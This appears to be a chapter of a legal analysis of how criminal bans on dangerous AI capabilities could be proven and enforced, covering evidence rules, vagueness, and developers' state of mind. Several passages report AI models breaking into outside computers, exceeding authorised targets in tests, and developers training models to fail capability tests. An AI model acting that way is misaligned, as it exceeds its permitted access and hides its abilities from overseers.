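A prosecutor would face another difficulty, because the bill bans a system with the trait, while METR measured a company. Anthropic's progress came from many people using several models, so a speed-up of 2 does not show which model had the forbidden capacity. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic statements about that threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that the model has not met it, and a stock-market filing dated one day later says that the company has. The filing relies on what Anthropic expects from future models. Both statements can be true, but neither proves that Anthropic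 already had a system covered by the bill.

Even the experts who saw the private data disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In a criminal trial, the defence could call those researchers as witnesses. But if Anthropic's threshold triggered a repair duty, "plausible" could be enough to require stronger security and another assessment.

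### Getting a test into evidence

Before a jury in a US federal court hears an expert explain a capability test, the judge has to decide whether the evidence is reliable enough. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering the expert to show four things, each more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
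- the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges deciding whether to admit scientific testimony consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. The list is flexible, and a method can pass without meeting every item. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen testimony for reliability to engineers and other technical experts.

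Larkfield's novice test would have a good chance of passing. It had a comparison group and blind marking, and a statistician can calculate the standard error. The defence would argue that the puzzles are a poor stand-in for making a weapon and that no accepted standard governs how hard testers should push a model. A judge might well leave those arguments to the jury. An expert would have more trouble presenting one of METR's three time horizons as Sol's true capability, because METR itself said that none of them was a robust measurement.

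Much of the evidence behind the acceleration estimate is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. A published summary would not be enough for a court that needed to check the method, but prosecutors can subpoena the data and a judge can restrict who sees it. The defence could then examine the data too, and METR has said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

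A company's own documents can be easier to use. Under the federal rules, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it, so prosecutors could show a jury a developer's system card or stock-market filing. They would still have to prove that the statement describes the forbidden capability, so careful phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "expect from future models" would matter a great deal.

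Other courts use different standards. New York courts still mainly ask whether a scientific method is generally accepted in its field, which could be hard to show for a new elicitation technique. Under England's Criminal Practice Directions, judges should consider whether an expert has properly accounted for a measurement's precision and margin of uncertainty. Under any of these standards, admission only lets the jury hear the evidence. Larkfield's test could be admissible and still leave a reasonable doubt, because it reliably shows only that Heron is close to the line.

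### Capabilities that a court can see

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a prosecutor could prove they were capable of it without using a benchmark. Server logs, the models' own records and a witness from Hugging Face could serve as evidence. The defence could dispute how much the people running the test had helped, but it could not plausibly argue that the models lacked the skill.

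The evidence on Anthropic's Claude is narrower, because a testing partner had given it internet access by mistake. Claude's intrusions are good evidence that it could break into the three organisations' computers, but they don't show that it could have escaped from a properly sealed test.

A single success can prove that a model has a capability, but even many failures cannot prove that it lacks the capability. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test based on it, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and might go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging evidence about its behaviour, but it would be a weak defence under a ban on the capability, because a model that stays within its limits may still know how to break out of them.

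Demonstration works best when a law specifies something the model does by itself, such as breaking into a protected computer or disabling a shutdown command. A court could have experts repeat the attempt on a sealed copy of the target. The statute would still need to state how often the model must succeed, because an attacker who can easily try a thousand times may be satisfied with a 1% success rate.

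"Substantial help" and "greatly accelerate" are different because they compare what happened with what would have happened without the model, and no single event can establish that comparison. If a novice makes a harmless virus with Heron's help, the jury still has to decide whether she could have done it with a search engine. In the 2026 trial, five people completed the whole workflow without AI.

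## When is a ban on a capability too vague to enforce?

A ban on a capability is too vague to enforce when people cannot tell which capabilities it prohibits, or when its wording lets enforcers decide. It is not vague merely because testers have trouble telling whether a particular model crosses a clearly defined line. Of the phrases in recent American bills, "could lead to" superintelligence would be the hardest to defend on its own, while "unreasonable risk" is easier to defend than it looks.

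### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

American courts strike down vague criminal laws under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) concerned an Oklahoma law that required firms working for the state to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". The state's labour commissioner accused a builder of paying labourers $3.20 a day when the current rate was $3.60. But employers in the area paid a range of wages, and nobody could say how far the locality extended. The Supreme Court held that a criminal law denies due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. It added that technical terms are acceptable if the people they apply to know what they mean.

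*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required people wandering the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification if the police asked. Officers detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years. The statute did not explain what made identification credible, so each officer decided for himself. The Court considered this opening for arbitrary enforcement a more serious defect than the lack of notice. An AI ban could give prosecutors similar freedom. If every leading developer has a model that arguably breaks the ban, an administration could charge only the companies it dislikes.

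### More tolerance for business, within limits

Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates business. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that required drivers carrying dangerous goods to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". The company had been charged after a truckload of carbon disulphide exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about 60 people. The Court upheld the rule partly because only a knowing violation was a crime. Prosecutors had to prove that a safer, practicable route existed and that the company knew of it or had wilfully failed to look for one. The Court also said it was not unfair for someone who deliberately goes very close to the line to bear the risk of crossing it. A prosecutor would surely use that argument against a developer that aimed to score just below a legal limit.

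*Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) upheld a village's licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court gave several reasons for tolerating some vagueness. Businesses can read the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. Civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones, so laws that impose them may be less precise. A law that punishes only people who know what they are doing is also less likely to catch someone by surprise.

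The fictional developer Larkfield has lawyers and plenty of time before a training run, so it would get the less generous treatment that courts give to businesses. A hobbyist who downloaded a model would have a better claim to be treated as an ordinary person. The maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill, 20 years in prison, is also much more severe than a village fine.

*Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) is the closest of these cases to a capability ban. Pennsylvania required doctors performing abortions to try to save the fetus if it was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe" that it "may be viable". Doctors could only estimate a fetus's chance of survival, and they disagreed about how high a chance counted as viability. The law did not make clear whether it depended on the doctor's own judgment or on what other experts would think, and a doctor could be guilty without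 being at fault. The Court struck down the law. The Court later withdrew the constitutional right to abortion, which may weaken *Colautti* as precedent, but the reasoning about criminal liability for disputed expert estimates would fit an AI developer's challenge to a capability ban very well.

Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind would answer only part of that objection. Prosecutors cannot prove that Larkfield's managers ignored a risk that its model Heron would "greatly" accelerate research until somebody decides how much acceleration counts as "greatly".

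### Risk in an imagined case

Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun after a felony conviction, a crime that then carried at most ten years in prison. A federal statute raised the sentence to at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. The statute's "residual clause" counted as violent any crime whose conduct presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

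Judges applying the clause used a method called the categorical approach, which required them to picture the ordinary case of Johnson's crime and judge the risk in that, rather than how dangerous Johnson himself had been. One judge might picture an owner who kept the shotgun in a cupboard, and another an owner who took it to a robbery. They then had to decide how much risk was "serious". The statute gave burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives as examples, but these differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

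The U.S. Supreme Court had already considered the clause in four cases before *Johnson v. United States* (2015). It had decided that fleeing the police in a car fell under the clause and drunk driving did not, but it had not found a test that lower courts could apply consistently. In *Johnson*, the majority held the clause void because judges could not tell how to estimate the risk of an imagined crime or how much risk was enough, and the two uncertainties together left too much to guesswork.

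The government warned that the ruling would endanger dozens of laws with phrases such as "substantial risk". The U.S. Supreme Court replied that those laws generally require judging how risky a person's conduct was on a particular occasion. In a passage that Indiana Courts (2015) reprints, the majority quoted an antitrust case, *Nash v. United States* (1913), for the point that a man's fate often depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree. Juries judge matters of degree whenever they decide whether someone drove recklessly.

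The justices applied the same reasoning in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), when the government tried to deport a permanent resident over two burglaries. The relevant clause covered felonies that by their nature carried a substantial risk of force, so judges again had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime. Justice Thomas's dissent argued that *Johnson* had depended on a combination of features, many of which this clause lacked. The majority thought the imagined case and the unclear threshold were enough to make the clause too vague. Although deportation is a civil matter, five justices applied the strict vagueness test used for criminal laws. A company facing dissolution under the American superintelligence bill might argue for the same treatment.

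In *United States v. Davis* (2019), which concerned longer sentences for using a gun in a violent crime, the government tried to save a similar clause by having juries consider what the defendants had actually done. The Court refused because the wording did not allow that reading and because it would have made more conduct criminal. Drafters who want a jury to judge the actual system have to write that into the statute.

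SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2015) raised the possibility that the real problem in *Johnson* was the categorical approach. If so, most capability bans are less vulnerable to vagueness challenges, because they concern an existing model that experts can examine. But some wording would still make the jury imagine something, such as a typical user, a modified version that nobody has made, or a successor that Heron could help to build.

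### The European test

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU country, forbids convicting people of something that was not an offence when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has inferred from this that the law must define offences clearly enough for people to foresee which acts are criminal. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament that does not meet this standard, but they can interpret it to fit the Convention if possible, or declare it incompatible.

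Greek courts convicted a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism after a conversation with a neighbour. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his religious freedom. It found no violation of Article 7, because published Greek judgments had made the offence clear enough. A new AI offence would have no earlier judgments to clarify it for the first developer charged.

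*Cantoni v. France* (1996) would help a prosecutor more. A supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C that French law reserved for pharmacies, and he complained that the definition of a medicine was too vague. The Court found that a broad definition may leave some cases in doubt if the law is clear in the large majority of them. It also expected people in business to take special care and to get legal advice if necessary.

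The European Court of Human Rights limits how vague a criminal offence can be. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), it ruled against Estonia, whose courts had convicted a senior official partly for exposing state property to risk. They had treated the risk itself as "significant damage", using criteria so broad that he could not have foreseen the result. A European prosecutor would face a similar objection if the offence were creating an AI risk that the law did not define.

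Larkfield's lawyer can explain what a statute means and how courts have applied it, but cannot tell Larkfield what Heron will be able to do after training. The duty to take advice therefore helps much more with unclear wording than with uncertain measurements.

### A vague line and an uncertain fact

The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague if people cannot tell which fact makes someone guilty, but not merely because that fact will sometimes be hard to prove.

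| | Fact easy to establish | Fact hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the company's records | Heron truly scores above 50 on a specified test, but the margin of error includes 50 |
| Vague line | A model "greatly" accelerates research, when everyone agrees that it doubled the pace | A model "could lead to" superintelligence |

If the law clearly defines what is banned but it is uncertain whether Larkfield broke it, the jury may acquit because of reasonable doubt. The law would remain in force, and better tests could lead to a conviction in a later case. Better tests do not help when the definition itself is vague, because nobody knows what result they should look for. A court may then strike down the law, and only the legislature can replace it.

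A ban can be vague even if it sets a numerical threshold. Suppose a statute bans any model that scores above 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored below 80% in one harness and above it in another, so unless the statute specifies the harness, it is unclear whether the ban covers Astra. The statute is also vague if it does not specify how to count attempts in which a model cheats. Once drafters have settled these points, the remaining problem is establishing whether a model scores above the threshold.

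### Attacking the whole law, or one charge

Larkfield might sue before training Heron and ask a court to declare the entire ban void. Or it might wait to be prosecuted and argue that the ban is too vague as applied to Heron. The court can then rule on Heron alone and leave the ban in force for other models.

*Hoffman Estates* makes it difficult to challenge a whole law as vague. Such a challenge succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications, and a business whose conduct the law clearly covers cannot complain that it would be vague for someone else. In *Johnson*, the majority weakened that rule by holding that a few obvious cases do not save a vague clause. Justice Alito dissented on this point. Lower courts still disagree about how far *Johnson* lets a clear offender challenge a law that applies to real conduct. A developer whose system plainly falls within a ban will therefore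 probably lose unless, as in *Johnson*, the wording gives judges no workable standard.

### Could lead to superintelligence

On its own, the phrase "could lead to" in the Sanders and Casar bill has both defects that the Court identified in *Johnson*. A jury would have to imagine the path from Heron to some future system and then decide how likely that path must be for the ban to apply.

Expert evidence would not settle the matter, so a conviction would depend on which forecast the jury believed. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that specialists at a workshop disagreed about how far AI could automate its own development. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes both the extent and the speed of that automation as uncertain.

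The best defence of the phrase is that it adds nothing for the prosecutor to prove. If the bill's six precursor traits are a complete list, Congress has already decided that each could lead to superintelligence, and the prosecutor only has to prove that Heron has one of them. American courts usually treat a list introduced by "means" as complete and one introduced by "includes" as a set of examples. The phrase is probably harmless if the list is complete, but if the traits are only examples, American courts would probably find it too vague, and it would also be hard to defend under Article 7. Even the developer of a very dangerous model could then challenge the open-ended part, because a clear example does not establish how likely the path to superintelligence has to be. The government would do better to base its charge against that developer on a listed trait.

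### Greatly accelerate

The vagueness argument against "greatly accelerate", in the first listed trait, starts with *Connally*. "Greatly" specifies neither an amount nor a baseline. It is also unclear whose research must go faster. Heron might triple the output of a small university group while hardly helping a large company that already has good tools.

In reply, the government could point to *Nash* and to the many crimes defined by words such as "substantial". The jury would be judging an actual system with a record of use. The companies concerned also study acceleration closely, and Anthropic's own threshold of a doubled pace could serve as a definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this threshold compares the current pace with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must also be a plausible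 cause of the increase.

A legislature that copied this threshold would draw a much better line, though people could still argue about when AI began to contribute "much". The threshold also covers a doubling that the company merely expects, which would make a forecast part of the crime. Someone would also have to establish whether a company had crossed the threshold. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in that assessment, read the result as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

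As written, the ban on systems that "greatly accelerate" research could probably survive a challenge to the whole law, because a system that did a year's research in a week would violate it under any reading. A developer whose system roughly doubled the speed of research would have a good defence. European judges would probably reach a similar result if they thought most cases were clear, but the sponsors claim that today's models can already automate research, which suggests that many cases would be borderline.

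The narrower bill Casar has proposed against recursive self-improvement would need its own definition of that term. *Connally* allows technical terms with a settled meaning, but this term has none. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some AI companies use it whenever AI feeds back into model development, while others use it only when AI works fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. Under the broad meaning, the whole industry is already doing it. AISI's primer uses the term only for full automation without human intervention. That would be a clearer line, but developers could still get around it with token human approval.

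### Exceeds human performance across most domains

If a ban covers AI systems that beat humans in "most" domains, a court can't apply it until somebody lists the domains. Suppose a system called Heron beats people at law, medicine and programming but not at engineering or management. If the prosecutor's expert counts management as one domain, Heron wins in three out of five and is banned. If the defence's expert divides management into hiring, budgeting and negotiation, Heron wins in three out of seven and is legal. The wording also leaves open which humans Heron has to beat.

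The government's strongest argument is that the phrase clearly covers some systems. A system that beat the leading specialists in every field tested would meet the definition under any list of domains, and its developer could hardly claim a lack of warning. Courts can also limit an unclear criminal law to the conduct it clearly covers. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a broad offence of depriving people of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. A judge might similarly read the AI ban as covering only systems that surpass the best humans in almost every field.

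That reading would probably save the law from a challenge by the developer of such a system. But it would do little to restrict slightly less capable models, and a legislature worried about superintelligence would want developers to stop there. If a court refused to narrow the phrase, Heron's developer would have a strong argument that the law gave no fair notice of whether it covered a model with uneven capabilities.

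### Unreasonable risk

California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would both have restricted models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Opponents of such wording can cite *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Jurors also lack the experience with outbreaks that began with a language model that they have with bad driving. To decide whether a model's risk is reasonable, they would have to estimate how many people might misuse it, how much damage those people would do and how much the model benefits everyone else.

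Yet criminal law regularly uses similar words. Recklessness depends on whether a risk was "substantial and unjustifiable". Federal product safety law has used "unreasonable risk of injury" since 1972, although an official usually turns the phrase into a specific standard or order before anyone can be punished for violating it. A jury would also be judging what Larkfield actually did with a real model, and the *Johnson* majority took care to protect laws that judge real conduct.

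"Unreasonable risk" is very likely a valid basis for a civil repair duty in America. A crime based on the same standard would be harder to defend against a vagueness challenge in borderline cases, particularly in Europe after *Liivik*. It would be easier to defend if the accused developer had published Heron's weights the day after its own testers reported that Heron had guided novices through making a pathogen.

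### What it costs to be precise

A vague law can do damage even if courts uphold it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, warns that an undefined term leads some companies to do more than the law requires out of caution and others to break it by accident. Drafters can usually be clearer, but this involves a tradeoff.

A complete list of forbidden abilities gives good notice if each item is well defined, but an ability nobody thought of stays legal until the legislature acts again. A compute threshold is clearer still, because a company can calculate the number before it starts training. But computing power is only a stand-in for danger. LawAI calls this kind of mismatch between a rule's wording and its purpose "governance misspecification". For example, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how companies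 increasingly improve models by letting them reason for longer when they answer, which makes the scale of the initial training a worse guide to what the models can do.

Legislatures can let an agency update the definition. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to change its thresholds, according to the Center for Data Innovation, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would start with a definition based on 10²⁶ operations and let the Secretary of Energy replace it, but only with Congress's approval, according to CongressDocket.

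Congress would have to give an agency this power explicitly. LawAI notes that defining frontier AI might count as a "major question", on which courts require clear authorisation from Congress. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If possession is an offence, an updated rule could criminalise owning a model that was legal the day before, so each new rule needs a period in which owners can comply.

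The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that regulators can easily keep definitions of dangerous models current, and proposes regulating the large companies that develop these models instead. This approach works well for duties such as audits and risk management, but a ban still needs a definition because the company has to know what it may not build.

Advance rulings would help a developer that is unsure whether its plans are legal. American companies worried about foreign bribery law can already describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which has 30 days to give an opinion. A favourable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is legal. Larkfield could similarly submit its training plan. But Heron can't be tested before it is trained, so the agency could approve only the plan, and Larkfield would need another ruling on the finished model. The agency would need enough specialists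 to answer quickly, and Larkfield would have to trust them with its secrets.

The most precise way to fix a vague ban is to name a test. Congress could replace "greatly accelerate" with a rule that a model has the banned capability if it completes at least 60 of 100 research tasks without human help. A schedule to the law would specify the version of the test, the harness, the spending limit for each task, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated. It would also state whether the threshold of 60 applies to the model's measured score or to an estimate of its true ability. Developers could then check their models before keeping or releasing them.

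If a test's tasks are public, developers can train a model to fail them or make it perform poorly under those conditions. If the tasks are secret, developers cannot run the test themselves, so they need an official tester or a closely matched practice version. A test that is hard today may also be a poor measure of danger in two years, when cheap models can pass it.

A repair duty is another way to deal with vagueness, because an official can turn a broad standard into a specific order for one company. "Do not create an unreasonable risk" becomes "do not release Heron's weights until it passes this test", and Larkfield faces punishment only for disobeying that order. Larkfield then knows exactly what it has to do, but an official can issue the order only after learning that Heron exists and deciding that it is dangerous.

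## What would a developer have to know to be guilty?

If a statute banned a dangerous capability without mentioning the developer's state of mind, American courts would probably require proof that the developer knew its model had that capability, not just that the model was powerful. Congress can set a lower standard if it does so clearly. The Sanders and Casar bill requires only recklessness, so someone who saw a serious risk that a model had a banned trait and carried on without a good reason could go to prison.

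### Knowing the facts, but not the law

In 1948 a scrap collector called Morissette took three tons of rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He thought the government had abandoned them, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider that. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction for taking government property. The statute did not mention criminal intent, but the Court would not assume that Congress had meant to eliminate that requirement.

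The closest precedent for a capability ban is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Federal agents found an AR-15 rifle in Staples's home. An ordinary AR-15 fires one shot per trigger pull, but someone had modified this one, and it fired automatically when the agents tested it. Staples testified that it had never done so for him. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute did not say what an owner had to know. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove Staples knew the rifle had the features of a machine gun. Otherwise, someone who inherited a rifle could go to prison for a feature he had never discovered.

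The wording of the superintelligence bill also makes a later gun case important. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a foreign student whose university had dismissed him fired two guns at a shooting range. The law punished anyone who "knowingly violates" a ban on gun possession by people unlawfully in the country. The Court required proof that he knew both that he had the guns and that he belonged to the banned group, because his status made otherwise innocent target practice a crime. On the same reasoning, the bill's recklessness requirement would have to cover whether the model has a banned trait, since training a model is otherwise lawful.

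Doctors may prescribe controlled drugs, which would otherwise be a crime, if they are authorised to. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors said they had believed their prescriptions were authorised. The U.S. Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorisation, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was acting without it or intended to. If a law made it a crime to knowingly develop a model without federal approval, the fictional developer Larkfield could similarly defend itself by showing that it had honestly misread the terms of its approval.

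Ignorance of the ban would not, however, be a defense for Larkfield. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company had shipped acids without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the shipping regulations. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, to be guilty, the company had to know it was shipping acid but did not have to know about the regulation.

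### Is a model more like a grenade or a rifle?

Courts have required less knowledge when the goods are obviously dangerous. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Congress to punish people who sold narcotics without knowing that the law covered the drugs. It reasoned that punishing careless sellers encourages them to find out what they are selling. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the Court held that people could be convicted of possessing unregistered hand grenades without knowing that the grenades were unregistered, since nobody would be surprised to learn that owning a hand grenade is not innocent.

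Even these cases required some knowledge. The defendants in *Freed* had to know that they had grenades, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in the acid case that someone who honestly thought he was shipping distilled water would be innocent.

A prosecutor would compare Larkfield's model, Heron, to a grenade, which anyone who has one should expect to be regulated. Frontier developers publish their own policies on biological weapons, so they have little reason to be surprised by regulation. Justice Stewart, dissenting in the acid case, thought jurors would have no difficulty inferring knowledge "on the part of those whose business it is to know".

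The rifle is the better comparison for a general model. In *Staples*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished guns from grenades because so many Americans lawfully own guns, and hundreds of millions of people now use language models lawfully. A model with a dangerous capability also looks the same as one without it. The Court expected prosecutors to be able to prove knowledge because firing an automatic weapon immediately reveals what it is. Larkfield needs volunteers, experts and several weeks to test whether Heron has a dangerous capability, and the result may still be wrong.

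The penalty also suggests that a court would require proof of a guilty mind. Crimes that don't require one have traditionally led to fines or short jail terms, and in *Rehaif* the possible sentence of ten years weighed against treating the offence as one of them. The maximum under the superintelligence bill is twenty years. A court might take a different view of a small model trained only on methods for altering viruses, because its maker would know what kind of thing he had, much as the defendants in *Freed* did.

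### Three developers with the same model

Suppose a law bans possession of any model that truly scores above 50 for helping novices make biological weapons, and a later expert test establishes that Heron's true score is 65. Larkfield kept Heron and sold access to it. What Larkfield knew at the time could have been very different:

- It tested and knew. Two good tests gave scores of 64 and 67.
- It suspected and avoided testing. Heron's predecessor had scored 48, the engineers expected a big jump, and Larkfield never ran the test.
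- It tested carefully and was wrong. A well-designed test gave 32, because of a fault in the harness that competent outside reviewers also missed.

| State of mind the law requires | Tested and knew | Suspected and avoided testing | Tested carefully and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to help people make weapons | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Knowledge of the capability | Guilty | Guilty only if wilfully blind | Not guilty |
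| Recklessness | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| Negligence | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty if the testing was reasonable |
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

None of the three developers wanted Heron to help anyone make a weapon, so none would be guilty if the crime required intent. Under strict liability all three would be guilty, including the one that did everything a regulator could have asked. A legislature that wants to punish the developer that avoided testing but not the careful one has to choose a standard between intent and strict liability.

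The developer must also have the required state of mind at the time of the act. In the case where Heron scored 64 and 67, Larkfield did not know those results while it was training the model, so it might be guilty of keeping the model but not of making it. To convict Larkfield of making it, a prosecutor would need earlier evidence, such as a forecast from smaller models that Heron would score above 50.

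A borderline result is harder to place in the table. If the careful test had given a score of 46, Larkfield would have known of a roughly 25% chance that Heron was over the line. It would have been aware of a risk without knowing that Heron was illegal, and whether keeping Heron was reckless would depend on what Larkfield did next. Restricting access and ordering a second test would look much less reckless than releasing the model the same week.

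### Wilful blindness

Avoiding a fact so as to deny knowing it can legally count as knowing it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The Court took this test from criminal law, though the case was about patents. A Hong Kong company had copied a French rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its own product infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying.

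Suppose Larkfield's forecasts put Heron near 65, and the head of research cancels the biology test and writes that she would rather not have the number on file. That very probably meets both conditions. If she had cancelled the test because she thought Heron was too weak to be dangerous, she would have been mistaken but not wilfully blind. If she had believed there was a 25% chance that Heron was dangerous, that would probably not be enough, because few people would call 25% a high probability, though it may support a charge of recklessness.

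The outcome is less clear if Larkfield never planned a test. The prosecution would argue that deciding not to test is a deliberate action, and the defence would dispute that. A legal duty to test would help the prosecution. In the acid case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted its *Boyce* ruling that a haulage company could be guilty if it "willfully neglected to exercise its duty" to look for a safer route. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a similar American duty would make it much harder for Larkfield to explain why it hadn't tested.

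The Model Penal Code is stricter with a developer that avoids testing. It treats someone as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes it does not. This applies even if he took no steps to avoid finding out. German law is stricter still, because someone who recognises that a result is possible and accepts it can count as acting intentionally.

### A small chance of a very large harm

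Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless only if they knowingly run a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

Under a ban on a capability, the relevant risk is that Heron has the capability, not that someone will use it to start an epidemic. A 25% chance that Heron has it would probably count as substantial. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a skier who killed another man, Colorado's Supreme Court said that a risk can be substantial even if it is well below 50%. Its example was pointing a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at another person and pulling the trigger.

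The chance of an epidemic becomes central if the offence is recklessly endangering people or creating an unreasonable risk of disaster. Suppose Larkfield's staff estimate that releasing Heron carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is an average of ten deaths a year, which almost nobody would call trivial, though a probability of 0.01% may seem so on its own. The Code refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, and the Colorado court considered both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Both support taking the number of deaths into account. Courts do not treat the risk of drunk driving as insubstantial, even though drunk drivers usually get home without killing anyone.

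A substantial risk may still be justified. If an operation is a patient's best chance, a surgeon may perform it even though it will probably kill the patient. Larkfield could argue that Heron will speed up medical research and save far more than ten lives a year. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to make this kind of argument, and objects that they cannot claim to predict the benefits accurately while saying they could not have predicted the harm. That objection is fair, but it would be unwise to ignore benefits just because they are uncertain.

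A jury could better judge the risk by asking whether Larkfield could have got most of the benefits with less danger. If a filter that costs $1 million a year would prevent nine of the ten expected deaths and barely affect medical research, Heron's benefits do not justify releasing it without the filter. This question is also easier for the jury, which would not have to estimate the total value of a general-purpose model.

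*The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that developers can also defend themselves by showing that they followed technical standards, ethics guides and professional advice. This would help show that their behaviour was not a gross departure from the norm. It would be less persuasive if the developers had written the standards themselves and knew that the standards left out the danger in question.

Under English law since *R v G* (2003), a person is reckless if he is aware of a risk and, given what he knows, it is unreasonable to take it. This test does not use the word "substantial", so a developer in London would find it harder to argue that a tiny chance of a disaster does not count.

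### What a company knows

US federal courts generally attribute employees' knowledge to their company. Larkfield may therefore count as knowing that Heron was over the line if the tester who marked its answers understood this, even if nobody told the chief executive. A junior tester's knowledge would not satisfy Britain's narrower rule for senior managers.

Suppose that no single person knew enough. A biologist at Larkfield knows that nearly every beginner fails at one laboratory step. An engineer knows that Heron guided three volunteers through the harmless version of that step, but doesn't know why it matters. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add such pieces of knowledge together, approving the trial judge's instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than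 $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. The court reasoned that companies divide work among their employees and should not escape liability because knowledge is divided as well.

Critics reply that knowing something means understanding it, and perhaps nobody at the bank had put the facts together. In a 1997 article, the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that courts had misread the case, which they thought was about wilful blindness. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court refused to let a jury combine innocent employees' scraps of information to find that a company knew about false claims. That was a civil case, so the argument against combining employees' knowledge in a criminal trial is, if anything, stronger.

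The theory is most convincing when managers have deliberately kept the pieces of information apart. If Larkfield barred its biologists from seeing Heron's test results after one of them raised an alarm, a court could reach the same result through wilful blindness. If the biologist and the engineer had never met, Larkfield was badly organised and perhaps negligent, but saying that it knew would be a stretch.

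### Officers who should have prevented it

A doctrine from food and drug law can make executives guilty because of their position. In 1943, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Dotterweich, the president of a company that shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. In *Freed*, the Court recalled that it had approved the penalty "though consciousness of wrongdoing be totally wanting".

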